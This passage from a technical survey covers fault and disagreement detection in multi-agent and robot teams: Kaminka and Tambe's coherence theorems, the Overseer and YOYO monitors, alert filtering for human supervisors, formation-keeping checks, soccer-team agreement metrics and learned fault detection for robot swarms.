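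Theorem 3 showed that a single watcher using coherence alone cannot detect failures in a way that is both sound and complete. Theorem 4 avoids that limit because each member knows its own plan for certain, and the team pools the alarms.

### A gap in the third case

The argument for the third case assumes more than the definitions provide. The member on P₁ stays silent if P₁ fits K's behaviour under Q. To reach a contradiction, the proof needs Q to fit K's behaviour under P₁, which does not follow from the first condition.

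Suppose that under P₁, helicopter 1 may fly at any speed up to 60 knots and flies at 30. Under P₂ it may fly at 50 to 100 and flies at 90, and under Q it may fly at 50 to 60 and flies at 55. An observer who sees 30 knots can infer P₁, and one who sees 90 can infer P₂, so helicopter 1 is a key agent for P₁ and P₂. But an observer who sees 55 knots can't rule out any of the three plans.

Suppose the other two helicopters have the same speeds but with the plans swapped, so that helicopter 2 flies at the ambiguous 55 knots under P₁ and helicopter 3 does so under P₂. Helicopter 2 is then a key agent for P₂ and Q, and helicopter 3 for P₁ and Q. Every pair of plans has a key agent, as the theorem requires. But if helicopter 1 executes Q, helicopter 2 executes P₁ and helicopter 3 executes P₂, all three fly at 55 knots. Each sees that its teammates' speeds fit its own plan, so none raises an alarm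 even though each is executing a different plan.

Theorem 4 therefore fails as stated. It holds if "fits" is symmetric, meaning that whenever P₁ fits an agent's behaviour under Q, Q also fits that agent's behaviour under P₁. If both members stay silent in the third case, P₁ and P₂ both fit K's behaviour under Q. By symmetry, Q belongs to both M(K/P₁) and M(K/P₂), and the contradiction follows.

The helicopter plans in the table pass this test, because each agent either flies or lands under a given plan, and two plans with the same visible behaviour always fit each other. The gap also matters only when the team has split at least three ways, since the first two cases do not use symmetry. *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (Kaminka and Bowling, 2002) includes a somewhat stronger form of symmetry in its definition of a key agent. *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*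 (Kaminka, 2008) calls it a strong assumption and leaves open what happens without it. A designer who knows in advance which plans fit which behaviour can check whether symmetry holds before the team is deployed.

### Plans without a key agent, and key agents out of sight

Some pairs of plans have no key agent. In a team without the scout, for example, one attacker may wait under W while the other halts under H. Both sit on the ground, so each concludes that the other is following the same plan. Theorem 3 then applies again, and the team has to choose between missed failures and false alarms.

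Kaminka and Tambe suggest looking for such pairs while designing the plans. The designer goes through every pair, marks those without a key agent as risky points, and requires the agents to communicate there. An agent can also check during a run by working out which plans its teammates could infer from its behaviour. Kaminka and Bowling point out that any agent becomes a key agent by announcing its plan, so one short message at the right moment may be enough. But the communication rule has to allow for lost messages. If an attacker reports only when it switches to H, its teammate cannot tell whether a report was lost or the attacker is still on W. Requiring a reply would reveal the loss.

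Theorem 4 also requires every member to see every key agent. This is hard in RoboCup soccer, where a player can typically see only two or three of its team's key agents at a time. In the helicopter team, all three members are key agents for some pair, so watching only key agents still means watching the whole team.

Kaminka's 2008 paper weakens the requirement. For each alternative P₂, a member that is executing P₁ but is not a key agent for P₁ and P₂ needs to watch only one key agent for that pair. The key agents for each pair must still all watch one another. With the symmetry assumption, detection remains sound and complete. But when Kaminka reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of RoboCup game situations, even this weaker condition held in only about 5% of them.

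At a minimum, the watching links must connect the whole team, because an agent that neither watches anyone nor is watched can change plans without anybody noticing. Kaminka conjectures that it would be enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other key agent for the same pair. This condition would cover more than 70% of the RoboCup situations, but he does not prove that it is enough. Until someone does, a soccer team that wants the guarantee has to fill the gaps with messages.

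### Overhearing a team

Agents that run on computers in different cities cannot see one another, and their messages may be their only observable behavior. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) used those messages to track a team that simulated the evacuation of civilians from a threatened area. The team had 11 to 20 agents, which four research groups had built for other purposes. Eight flew helicopters, and others took a human commander's instructions, planned routes and looked up enemy threats. Each agent had a separate wrapper program that handled its coordination using STEAM, Tambe's teamwork rules. In trial runs, people in different states sometimes phoned one another frantically to find out whether the team was still working.

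In a 15-minute run, 11 agents normally exchanged about 100 messages. Having them report their state regularly at the necessary resolution would have taken about 50,000 messages, and having them report every change of plan would have taken about 2,000. Reporting would also have meant modifying programs already installed at several laboratories. Overseer, the monitor that Kaminka and colleagues built, instead used the agents' routine messages, in which they announced that they were starting or ending a plan. It assumed that these announcements were truthful. On average it received one message for every 20 changes of state, so it had to infer most changes from the absence of messages.

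Overseer's first version kept a separate probability for each plan of each agent and updated it at every time step. It treated the end of a plan as a random event that becomes neither more nor less likely as the plan goes on. If a flight lasts 60 steps on average, the probability that it ends during the next step is 1 − e^(−1/60), or about 1.7%. Two further numbers describe each change from a plan X to a plan Y: π, the probability that Y comes next once X has ended, and μ, the probability that the agent announces the change. When no message arrives, the probability that Overseer moves from X to Y is

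b(X) × (1 − e^(−λ)) × π × (1 − μ),

where b(X) is its current belief that the agent is executing X and λ is one divided by X's average duration. If agents never announced the end of the flight, Overseer's belief that a helicopter was still flying would fall to 37% after 60 silent steps. If they always announced it, μ would be 1, and silence would rule out that the helicopter had gone on to the next plan.

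When a message arrives, it identifies the plan but not always which occurrence of it. For example, the helicopters land troops twice, at the pickup point and again at the drop-off point. For each possible occurrence, Overseer multiplies μ, π and its belief that the agent had just finished the preceding plan. If several plans could have come before, it adds up their products. It then scales the results so that they sum to 1. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of plans and transitions, whereas a standard probabilistic network would need time exponential in the square of the number of plans.

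The first version was fast, but combining the most likely state of each agent gave the right answer less than 4% of the time. Some agents hardly ever sent messages, and durations varied too much for averages to help. Travelling, for example, took anywhere from 15 seconds to almost two minutes. The score is better than it looks if an answer counted only when the whole team's state was right. With 11 agents and independent errors, a monitor that was right about each agent 75% of the time would be right about all of them only 4% of the time.

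### What team structure adds

The second version used its designers' knowledge of the relationships between the agents. Suppose one transport helicopter announces that it has begun transport operations. Overseer can use this message to update its estimate for both the transport and escort subteams. The whole transport subteam shares that plan, so Overseer infers that the other transport helicopters have begun it too. Transport operations are part of the landing-zone manoeuvres, which the two subteams carry out together, so the escorts must also have reached the manoeuvres, where their role is to escort.

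Overseer also used rules about who reports what. Nobody can predict which helicopter will reach the civilians first, but one of them will, and it will then send their location. The second version therefore defines μ as the probability that at least one member of the team announces a change. If the team always announces the end of its flight, then until Overseer detects that message, it can rule out that anyone has started the landing-zone manoeuvres. Overseer learned these rules by recording which changes came with a message in one run and applying the record to others.

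Kaminka and colleagues compared the versions on ten runs, checking the team's true state 22 to 45 times in each. According to *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, assuming agreement and choosing at random among the remaining hypotheses raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points. Adding either average durations or expected messages improved accuracy further, and using both gave an average of 84%, ranging from 72% to 97%. Expected messages usually helped more than durations because they often left only one or two hypotheses, whereas the version using durations had to rank 10 to 20.

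The exceptions were two runs in which more agents crashed or stopped responding. Overseer had learned its message rules from successful runs, so the rules did not cover the messages agents exchange while recovering from a failure. In those two runs, durations were a better guide than expected messages.

Losing some messages did less harm. In three of the runs, the researchers hid a random 10% of the messages from Overseer and set its probability of observing each predicted message to 90% instead of 100%. Accuracy fell by less than 8% in two runs and by slightly more than 10% in the third, one of the runs with many crashes.

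Five novices also worked through the same three runs, with printed messages, diagrams of the plans and unlimited time, and averaged about 60%. The one expert, Kaminka himself, did much better than Overseer in Overseer's worst run and somewhat worse in the other two. He already knew those runs, so the comparison is demanding for Overseer, but it rests on one person.

All this accuracy comes from assuming that the team agrees. Overseer's final algorithm, YOYO*, keeps one tree of plans for the whole team, and each entry means that every member of the relevant subteam is executing that plan. Adding an agent adds one entry to a list of team members, whereas the first version needed another copy of the tree. But the single tree cannot represent two members of a subteam following different plans. In the lost-message failure from the helicopter missions, YOYO* would infer from the scout's message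 that both attackers had switched to plan J, even though one never received it. YOYO* assumes the same-plan relationship to infer what the agents are doing, so a monitor that also has to test the relationship needs evidence that can contradict it.

### Disagreements among thousands of agents

Kaminka and Bowling's algorithm, YOYO, uses this weakness to detect disagreements. It also keeps a single tree that can represent only agreement, and it raises an alarm when the observations no longer fit. In robot soccer, the whole team should be either playing or, during an interruption, standing in its home positions. If a defender is standing still for an interruption and sees a forward running towards the opponents' goal, no single entry for the team fits both players, so YOYO raises an alarm. It raises no false alarms, but like any single monitor that uses the most coherent hypothesis, it misses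 disagreements hidden by ambiguous behaviour.

The alternative was RESL, the program from the helicopter experiments, which kept a separate tree for each agent. With N agents and L plans, there can be up to Lᴺ combinations to search, whereas YOYO's worst-case time is proportional to N × L². Kaminka and Bowling generated random monitoring problems with up to 3,000 agents and ran 30 trials for each team size. At 3,000 agents, RESL averaged 400 to 650 seconds of processor time in the three test domains with ambiguous behaviour, while YOYO took less than half a second. In a fourth domain, where each observation matched exactly one plan, RESL's time grew only linearly. In Kaminka's later tests of that domain, RESL was almost as fast as YOYO.

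The comparison exaggerates the need for a new algorithm. For a simple team, a monitor with separate lists of candidate plans can check whether any plan appears on every list, which takes time proportional to N × L. If none does, the agents definitely disagree. The monitor needs to search through combinations only to work out how the team has split. YOYO cannot work that out either, because it detects that a disagreement exists but not which agents are involved or how far it extends. With 3,000 agents, that leaves most of the diagnosis undone.

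### Deciding which alarms a person should see

Many teams have a human supervisor, and large teams can produce more alarms than one person can handle. A team of 300 has 44,850 pairs of agents. If a check on each pair gives a false alarm once every 10,000 minutes, the supervisor gets more than four false alarms a minute. Hospitals have a similar problem. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) cites a study of a paediatric intensive care unit in which 86% of the alarms were false.

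Wilkins and colleagues built assistants for supervisors of a military operation with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and for supervisors of a handful of unmanned ground and air vehicles. In both settings, the assistants used reports from the agents, an approach Kaminka and colleagues had rejected for the evacuation team. Reports were practical here because the agents already reported their state or could easily do so, for example with a satellite positioning device, and the network had enough capacity. The assistants also needed less information about each agent, because a human made the final decisions and could allow for missing reports.

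The assistants compare incoming reports with the team's shared plan. Wilkins and colleagues sort the alerts into eight categories, including violated plan constraints, enemy activity, predicted problems, new opportunities and faults in the system itself. A teammate who is late or out of position violates a plan constraint, so many relationship failures would belong in that category. The categories need different tests because their data differ. For example, reports of friendly positions are precise, while reports about the enemy come from sensor networks and are highly uncertain.

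When the assistant detects a possible problem, it first estimates how valuable an alert would be to its user, then uses that estimate to decide whether to show the alert and in what form. The estimate can depend on the task, the user's preferences and how busy the user is. As a simple illustration, an alert is worth giving if the probability that the problem is real, multiplied by the harm the user could still prevent, exceeds the harm the interruption would cause. A lost vehicle might justify an alert on a quiet patrol but not during an attack that does not depend on that vehicle.

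Considering the value of each alert also helps limit alerts that repeat as a situation gets worse. Suppose a vehicle is running five minutes late for a meeting. With a fixed threshold of five minutes, the supervisor would get an alert at five minutes and more at six, seven and eight, despite already knowing about the delay. A second alert becomes valuable when the delay changes a decision, for instance because the other vehicles can no longer wait. Wilkins and colleagues found that such repeated alerts were a common problem, whether agents deviated from the plan in time, location or use of supplies.

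Experts in the two fields judged fewer than 10% of the assistants' alerts to be unwanted. That figure is not directly comparable with the hospital's 86%, because a true alert can be unwanted if the user already knows about the problem. It also excludes failures that produced no alert. An assistant that withholds low-value alerts deliberately gives up complete detection, and its estimates of value determine which broken relationships go unreported to the supervisor.

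## Taking turns, keeping to roles and holding formation

The guarantees so far apply to teams whose members should all follow the same plan. Under other relationships, different observations count as evidence of a failure, so a monitor can guarantee different things.

### When sameness is the failure

No two of Kaminka and Tambe's helicopters may shoot at the same time, but limited communication sometimes led two of them to pop up from behind the hill together. ISIS'97 and ISIS'98, two simulated soccer teams from the same research group, each divided their 11 players into four sub-teams with separate plans: midfielders, attackers, defenders and "goalies" (the goalkeeper and two close defenders). When communication failed, players sometimes started following another sub-team's plan. An attacker that stays in its own half, for example, may have started to act as a defender.

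Under mutual exclusion, the monitor compares plans as before, but a match now signals a failure, which reverses the guarantees. The most coherent hypothesis assumes that agents agree wherever the observations allow it. This made detection sound under the same-plan rule, but here it makes detection complete, because the monitor reports a failure whenever agents could be running the same plan. Detection is now sound under the least coherent hypothesis, which assumes that agents differ unless the observations rule that out.

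Kaminka and Tambe prove both results, again assuming that the candidate plans always include the true one. For soundness (Theorem 5), suppose n agents follow n different plans. The true hypothesis then has a coherence of 1, the lowest possible value, so the least coherent hypothesis must also have a coherence of 1. It therefore contains no match and raises no alarm. For completeness (Theorem 6), suppose two agents follow the same plan. The true hypothesis then contains at most n − 1 distinct plans, and the most coherent hypothesis contains no more than that. At least two of the n agents must therefore share a plan in the most coherent hypothesis, which triggers an alarm.

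In the proofs, a run counts as free of failures only if every agent follows a different plan. The helicopters' rule is looser, since two of three helicopters may share the plan to hide while the third shoots. Coherence can't be used to tell this permitted case (hide, hide, shoot) from a violation (hide, shoot, shoot), because both have three agents and two plans and so score 3/2.

A designer can apply the same logic as the theorems by counting shooters instead of plans. A monitor is sound if it raises an alarm only when at least two helicopters are shooting under every hypothesis, and complete if it raises one whenever at least two are shooting under at least one hypothesis. If two helicopters are above the hill and an observer can't tell whether either is shooting, the complete monitor raises an alarm and the sound one does not.

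The soccer rule also differs from the rule in the proofs, because 11 players with four plans must share some of them. The theorems still apply to any two players from different sub-teams. If an attacker and a defender have the same plan, one of them has the wrong plan, but comparing the two doesn't show which. Comparing the attacker with the other attackers can help, because members of a sub-team should have the same plan.

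A per-agent check could also catch a drifting player by comparing its current plan with its original assignment. If every player belongs to a fixed sub-team, each has exactly one acceptable plan, so the allowed joint states form a product set. The check works only if the player still has the correct assignment on record. If the player wrongly believes that it is a defender, a check that relies on that belief will miss the error.

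### Why key agents are not enough

Under Theorem 4, a team can detect disagreements soundly and completely if every pair of plans has a key agent, whose visible behaviour differs between the two. Kaminka and Tambe note that this result does not extend to mutual exclusion, and they leave the problem for future work. A watcher only has to rule out its own plan for a teammate to detect a disagreement, but it has to rule out every other plan to detect a match.

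The four plans from the helicopter missions show how much harder this is. Every pair of these plans has a key agent, but each visible helicopter action fits two plans. If a rule prohibited two helicopters from following the same plan, a watcher comparing itself with a single teammate could never be certain of a violation.

A stronger condition would restore the guarantee. Whenever two agents share a plan they should not share, at least one of them must behave in a way that fits no other plan. The other agent knows its own plan and can rule out all alternatives for its teammate, so it raises an alarm. There are no false alarms as long as the candidate plans always include the true one.

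A visible missile launch would satisfy this condition, but by the time one helicopter sees the other's launch, both are already shooting. If even a brief violation does harm, the team needs a way to prevent violations, such as the locks that some teams of LLM agents share.

### Comparing agents with the same role

Kaminka and Tambe's same-plan check does not compare individual plans, so it can miss failures in them. In one mission, three helicopters were supposed to take off from their base and leave together. One pilot failed to process its orders correctly and hovered over the base while the others flew away. All three had selected the same team plan, so the check found no problem. The pilots differed in how they had chosen to fly, which determined their speed and altitude.

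The monitor detected the failure with a role-similarity check. The hovering pilot compared its flying with that of another subordinate in the formation, and the two differed enough for it to report a possible failure.

It is hard to decide how much difference between agents is too much. Suppose the check flags two helicopters with the same role if their speeds differ by more than 30 knots or their altitudes by more than 30 metres. A helicopter hovering while its partner flies at 80 knots would trigger an alarm. During an attack, the same limits would also flag one helicopter for hiding while its partner is in the air, even though taking turns requires this. Comparing how many times each has attacked in the last ten minutes would make more sense there. Two robots searching a field should move at similar speeds but in different places, so a measure that rewarded robots for staying close together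 would favour a bad search.

Kaminka and Tambe found that such measures depend on the task and are hard to reuse. Their system treats a dissimilarity as a possible failure, which the diagnosis step must verify. They add that some detected failures matter more than others. A pilot that slows down to go round a hill and one that never leaves the base may both differ from their partners, but only the second needs help.

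### Checking a formation

A formation check needs a planned position for each vehicle. If pᵢ is the position of vehicle i, p_L the leader's position and oᵢ the planned offset from the leader, the position error is

eᵢ = |pᵢ − (p_L + oᵢ)|.

Suppose two vehicles drive north side by side at 5 metres per second, and the follower's planned position is 50 metres east of the leader. The check raises an alarm if the follower is more than 5 metres from its planned position or the vehicles' headings differ by more than 10 degrees. If the follower is 53 metres east of the leader and 3 metres behind, it is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 metres, from its planned position, and it passes. If it is in position and then veers off by 15 degrees, it exceeds the heading limit at once but takes almost four seconds to exceed the distance limit.

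A fixed heading limit can also flag a vehicle that is correctly returning to its place. *Behavior-based Formation Control for Multi-robot Teams* (Balch and Arkin, 1999) describes driverless army vehicles that, when far out to one side, turn up to 90 degrees away from the formation's direction to get back into place. The check works better if it flags only headings that increase the position error.

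The choice of reference point also affects which faults are visible. When the leader is the reference point, its own error is always zero. Khalastchi and Kalech note that a navigation fault in an aircraft leading a formation might make the whole formation fail its mission. Every follower could hold its position perfectly while following the leader to the wrong place, so errors measured relative to the leader would not reveal the fault.

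Another option is to measure positions from the centre of the team. If one of four robots falls 40 metres behind, the centre moves back by 10 metres. The straggler appears to be 30 metres out of position, and each of the other three appears to be 10 metres too far forward. If the limit on position error is 5 metres, one fault produces four alarms. The same effect can help a team stay together. Balch and Arkin saw robots hold back for one stuck behind an obstacle, because it held the centre back.

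A robot can also measure its position from one neighbour. Small errors then add up along the line. If each of three followers is 5 metres too far from the robot it measures from, all three pass the check, but the last is 15 metres out of place relative to the leader.

### Drift and planned changes of shape

Robots can drift out of formation even when nothing is broken. Balch and Arkin simulated teams of four robots spaced 50 metres apart and counted a robot as out of formation when it was more than 5 metres from its place. They chose this limit arbitrarily and used it to score the robots, not to trigger alarms. The robots had perfect information about one another's positions, with no delays. On a 500-metre course with a single right-angled turn, they were out of formation for 17% to 32% of the time on average, depending on the shape of the formation and the reference point. On a straight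 course with obstacles covering 2% of the ground, they were out of formation for 23% to 39% of the time. An alarm set at 5 metres would therefore have been active for at least 17% of an average run, even though nothing was broken.

Real vehicles add measurement errors and delays. Messages between Balch and Arkin's army vehicles sometimes took up to seven seconds to arrive. By then, a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second could be 35 metres from the position it reported.

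Raising the limit to 25 metres would prevent many of these false alarms. If a robot stops while the others continue at 5 metres per second, the alarm would come only slightly later, after five seconds instead of one. But if a robot falls behind by only 0.1 metres per second, the delay grows from 50 seconds to more than four minutes. The check could instead raise an alarm only when the error stays above 5 metres for 30 seconds. This would prevent false alarms from short detours, but it would also miss a robot with faulty steering that swings out of position and back every 20 seconds.

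Planned changes of shape cause much larger errors. Suppose a team switches from driving side by side to driving in a column. A robot that was 50 metres to the leader's right now belongs 50 metres behind it, about 71 metres from its current position. A monitor that applies the new shape immediately will raise an alarm before the robot has had time to move, while one that keeps the old shape will raise an alarm when the robot moves to its new place.

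A turn has a similar effect even if the shape stays the same. The last robot in a column of four is 150 metres behind the leader, so its planned position jumps by 212 metres if the column's direction instantly changes by 90 degrees. Columns that followed a leader did worst in Balch and Arkin's turning test, with an average error of 21 metres.

The monitor can allow time for the change. A robot moving at 2 metres per second relative to the leader needs about 35 seconds to cover 71 metres. But during that time, the monitor can't use distance alone to distinguish a slow robot from one that never received the order.

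The monitor also has to determine when a formation rule applies. When the helicopters reach the way-point, the scout should leave the attackers behind, so the monitor has to stop checking the formation there. If the monitor infers the wrong team plan, it will apply the wrong formation rule.

### Parker's study of what followers need to know

Robots face the same problem when they try to hold a formation. Parker (1993), in *Designing control laws for cooperative agent teams*, asked how much each robot needs to know beyond what it can sense nearby. Parker (1994), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation*, describes such a study in full. Simulated robots had to stay side by side while a leader followed a route and all of them avoided obstacles. Parker tested four versions of the rule for keeping formation, each using more information than the last, and ran each version ten times.

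The study measured the time to complete the mission and the formation error. At each time step, Parker added up the distances between the followers and their proper places, using the leader's position as the reference:

formation error at time t = Σ dᵢ, over all robots except the leader.

She then added up these values over the whole run and divided the total by the completion time, so that slower runs would not score worse just for lasting longer.

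| What the followers know | Completion time | Formation error |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of neighbouring robots | Baseline | Baseline |
| Also that the whole team should form one line | 10% lower | 15% lower |
| Also the next way-point | 38% lower | 22% lower |
| Also the leader's whole route | Little further change | 32% lower |

The followers with only local information did well on smooth routes without obstacles, but a sharp turn could break up the line. In one example, the leader turned right, towards the side where two robots were following in a chain. The nearer robot was then far out of position and turned back. The outer robot aimed for a place to the right of its neighbour, as its rule required, which took it out of line with the rest of the team.

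Knowing that all the robots should form one line gave the outer robot a better target. But the followers still could not tell whether the leader was turning along the route or only avoiding an obstacle, so they sometimes turned back unnecessarily. Knowing the next way-point let them tell the difference. When they knew the whole route, the robots on the inside of the turn could stop early and wait for the line to swing round. This reduced the formation error but hardly affected the completion time, because robots without the full route still had time to correct their positions before the leader arrived.

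Parker's 1994 account shows that healthy robots keep formation better when they combine local observations with knowledge of the team's goal and route. Parker varied the routes, the number of robots, the formations and the obstacles, but reports no runs in which a robot broke down. The results therefore do not measure fault tolerance, although Kaminka and Tambe summarise Parker's 1993 work as showing that robots are most fault-tolerant when they monitor both one another and their progress towards the goal.

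A monitor with access to the route can determine whether the leader's turn should change every agent's planned position or the followers should continue straight ahead. This should reduce false alarms at turns, although the study did not test alarms.

### Measuring agreement after a soccer match

A soccer match often leaves no time to diagnose a disagreement and recover from it. Kaminka and Tambe therefore also used relationship checks after matches to give the designers feedback. Their program, Teamore, reads a record of each player's plans, so it does not have to infer them from behaviour.

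Teamore measures how long the players take to agree on a new plan. A "switch" begins when at least one player selects a new team plan and ends when all players agree again. If one player changes plan at tick 100 of the simulation, another at tick 104 and the last at tick 109, the switch lasts nine ticks. The average time to agreement (ATA) is the mean length of the switches in a match. It ranges from 0, for a team whose players always change plans together, to 6,000, the length of a match in ticks, for a team that disagrees from beginning to end.

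Kaminka and Tambe had ISIS'97 and ISIS'98 play the same opponent, Andhill'97, with and without communication between players. ISIS'97 played about 15 matches under each condition and ISIS'98 played 30. Teamore calculated the ATA separately for two sub-teams of three players each.

| Measure | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| ISIS'97 goalies, mean ATA in ticks | 32.80 | 5.79 |
| ISIS'97 defenders, mean ATA in ticks | 57.5 | 6.81 |
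| ISIS'97, mean goal difference | −4.36 | −3.38 |
| ISIS'98 goalies, mean ATA in ticks | 13.28 | 3.65 |
| ISIS'98 defenders, mean ATA in ticks | 12.99 | 3.98 |
| ISIS'98, mean goal difference | −2.13 | −1.53 |

Messages sped up agreement in all four sub-teams, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without messages, the ISIS'97 goalies took 27 ticks longer per switch to agree, while the ISIS'98 goalies took fewer than 10 ticks longer. Kaminka and Tambe attribute the smaller delay to the newer players' better knowledge of the field, which can partly replace knowledge of teammates. For example, if every defender can see that the ball has changed sides, each can select the right plan without a message.

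Vision did not completely replace messages, since the ISIS'97 goalies with messages still agreed faster than the ISIS'98 goalies without them. The explanation also rests on a comparison of two complete teams. An experiment that changed only the players' vision would test it more directly.

The goal differences are weaker evidence. Without communication, the average goal difference worsened by about one goal per match for ISIS'97 (p = 0.032) and by 0.6 goals for ISIS'98 (p = 0.13), and only the ISIS'97 change was statistically significant. Kaminka and Tambe conclude that a designer could remove communication from ISIS'98 relatively safely. But a p-value of 0.13 is consistent with effects ranging from a gain of about 0.2 goals per match to a loss of about 1.4, so the true loss for ISIS'98 could be as large as the one measured for ISIS'97.

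A team that agrees faster does not necessarily play better. ISIS'97 with messages had a lower ATA than ISIS'98 without them, but it lost by more goals. A team can also agree quickly on a bad plan, or get a perfect ATA of 0 by never changing plans. Kaminka and Tambe leave open whether ATA correlates with performance.

Averaging can also hide how much of a match a team spends in disagreement. A team with 100 switches of five ticks each disagrees for 500 ticks and has an ATA of 5, while a team with two switches of 50 ticks each disagrees for only 100 ticks but has an ATA of 50. A designer who wants to know how long players disagree therefore also needs the total time.

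The figures can also help decide how long a same-plan check should wait before raising an alarm during a match. Even with messages, the sub-teams took four to seven ticks on average to agree, so an alarm at the first disagreement would sound during many ordinary changes of plan. Waiting 20 ticks would avoid most of these alarms if switches rarely last much longer than average. If communication then failed, a 20-tick wait would produce frequent alarms for the ISIS'97 defenders, whose switches took 57.5 ticks on average without messages.

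## Box-pushing robots and swarms that learn what normal cooperation looks like

In all the cases so far, a designer had to state the relationship, such as "everyone follows the same plan" or "stay 50 metres east of the leader". A program can also learn a relationship from records of how a team normally behaves, and a monitor then raises an alarm when the current behaviour is too different. This suits tasks whose rules are hard to write down. For example, two robots pushing a long box constantly adjust to each other, and a designer would struggle to list every acceptable combination of speeds, distances and turns.

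### One model for the whole team

Li and Parker (2009) describe a learning monitor, SAFDetection (sensor analysis based fault detection). They built it for tightly coupled tasks, in which each robot's next move depends on what its teammates are doing. During normal runs, a clustering algorithm groups similar sensor readings, and each group becomes a state. The program records how often each state follows each of the others. In later runs, it raises an alarm when the readings depart from this pattern.

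The program can learn a separate model for each robot, or it can pool the robots' readings and treat the team as one machine. Khalastchi and Kalech report that Li and Parker compared the two approaches on robots that pushed a box together, and injected several kinds of communication fault. Monitoring the team as one machine detected more faults than monitoring each robot separately.

In a simplified example, two robots take turns pushing the ends of a box, and each sends a message when it is the other's turn. In normal runs, one robot is always pushing while the other waits. Each second, there is a 90% chance that they keep their roles and a 10% chance that they swap. Then a message gets lost, and both robots wait. In the first robot's own model, the switch from pushing to waiting has a probability of 10%, and each further second of waiting has a probability of 90%. The second robot simply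 continues to wait. If the alarm threshold is 1%, neither model raises an alarm. The joint model contains only the states (push, wait) and (wait, push), so it raises an alarm as soon as (wait, wait) occurs.

A per-robot model that also learned how long a wait normally lasts would eventually catch this failure, because neither robot ever starts pushing again. It would not catch both robots briefly pushing at once, because each robot's push looks normal on its own.

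Li and Parker directly tested whether joint monitoring catches more faults, but the faults they injected favour the joint model. A lost message usually leaves each robot looking normal, whereas a jammed wheel would probably show up in one robot's own readings. Khalastchi and Kalech also give no detection or false-alarm rates. A monitor can detect more faults by raising more alarms, so the result supports joint monitoring but doesn't show how large the benefit is.

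False alarms are a particular risk for joint models because the number of combinations grows exponentially with team size. Many correct combinations may never occur in training, so the monitor could flag them as failures when they first appear.

The original version of SAFDetection processed all the robots' data on one server and did not scale well to large teams. In the 2009 version, each robot selects and clusters its own data, and the robots use the results to build models of each robot and of the whole team. Li and Parker tested it on physical robots and in simulation, and report that it detects faults within individual robots and in the interactions between them.

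A learned model gives little information about the cause of a failure. Khalastchi and Kalech describe two robots that are supposed to push an obstacle to the left, which requires the right-hand robot to push faster. Instead, both move at the same speed, so the obstacle goes straight ahead. The robots may have failed to agree on a speed, the order to start may have arrived late, or the right-hand robot may have miscalculated. A joint model could detect that this combination of speeds is unusual, but it would raise the same alarm for all three causes.

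### Why swarms need fault detection

A robot swarm consists of many simple robots that react to their neighbours without central control. Early researchers expected swarms to tolerate faults because they contain so many interchangeable robots. Later work found that failed robots can disrupt healthy ones and make the whole task fail.

Khalastchi and Kalech give the example of a swarm searching for a survivor. The robot that finds the survivor lights a beacon, and the others pass on how many steps away it is. A robot that cannot move does little harm, but one that lights its beacon by accident sends the whole swarm to the wrong place.

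In a swarm that moves as a group, a stopped robot can hold back many others. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, explain that its healthy neighbours can become "anchored" to it. Each robot tries to stay a set distance from those around it, so the neighbours hang back, and then their own neighbours do too.

One early method for finding dead robots imitates fireflies. Each robot has a flashing light and adjusts its timing to the flashes around it until the whole swarm flashes together. If a robot stops flashing, its neighbours can conclude that it has failed. Researchers demonstrated this method on real robots, but only for complete failures. It would not detect a robot whose wheels are stuck but whose light still works.

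Flashing together is a relationship specified by a designer. Lau and co-workers took a step towards learning such relationships with foraging robots that shared their performance data with their neighbours. Each robot used a statistical test to decide whether its own performance was an outlier. This resembles the role-similarity check on helicopters, except that the neighbours' results determine how much difference is acceptable. The method works only if the task provides a score that robots can update often, and flocking, for example, may not provide one.

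### Describing a neighbour with six features

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, developed a method that needs no task score. They tested it in simulation on 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots 7.5 cm across, in an arena of 3 by 3 metres. Each robot observes the others within one metre and describes each of them with six yes-or-no features:

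| Feature | The value is 1 if the observed robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | Has a neighbour within 15 cm for most of the last 10 seconds |
| 2 | Has a neighbour 15 to 30 cm away for most of the last 10 seconds |
| 3 | Has covered more than 15% of the distance it could have covered in 10 seconds |
| 4 | Changes direction while moving in more than 5% of observations |
| 5 | Does so in more than 5% of observations with a neighbour within 30 cm |
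| 6 | Does so in more than 5% of observations with no neighbour within 30 cm |

An observer can measure only the distance and direction from itself to other robots, so it has to calculate how far apart two of them are. If they are at distances a and b, and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them is

√(a² + b² − 2ab cos θ).

For example, if one robot is 40 cm away, another is 50 cm away, and they are 10 degrees apart, the distance between them is about 12.7 cm. This counts towards feature 1.

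The last three features use every observation so far, not just those from the last 10 seconds. The observer estimates the share of turns as (1 + number of turns) ÷ (2 + number of observations), which keeps the estimate from being extreme when there are few observations. Three turns in 100 observations give 3.9%, so the feature is 0, and five turns give 5.9%, so it is 1.

The observed robot reports how sharply it is turning, and the observer measures how far that robot has moved. The observer divides each value by its maximum, multiplies the results, and counts a turn only if the product exceeds 10%. A robot whose wheels are spinning on the spot may report a turn, but the observer doesn't count it because it sees no movement.

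Neighbours then exchange their descriptions, and each robot takes a majority vote on every feature. This reduces the effect of noisy sensors and brief observations.

### Treating common behaviour as normal

Six yes-or-no features can form 64 patterns. To decide which are normal, each robot runs a simulation based on the immune system, in which "effector" cells attack and "regulatory" cells suppress the attacks. Each pattern corresponds to a substance that the immune system may or may not react to. The more neighbours show a pattern, the more places the simulated cells can attach to.

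An attached effector cell multiplies if no regulatory cell is beside it, while a regulatory cell multiplies only if an effector cell is beside it. The effector cells take over when a pattern is rare, but the regulatory cells can limit their growth when it is common, and Tarapore and colleagues chose the starting numbers so that this happens. The program labels a pattern normal if the regulatory cells outnumber the effector cells, and abnormal otherwise. Cells that match similar patterns also count, but their weight falls as the patterns become less alike.

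A robot labels the patterns ten times a second. After nine seconds it has 90 labels for each neighbour, and the majority label becomes its vote. The robots spend the tenth second exchanging votes.

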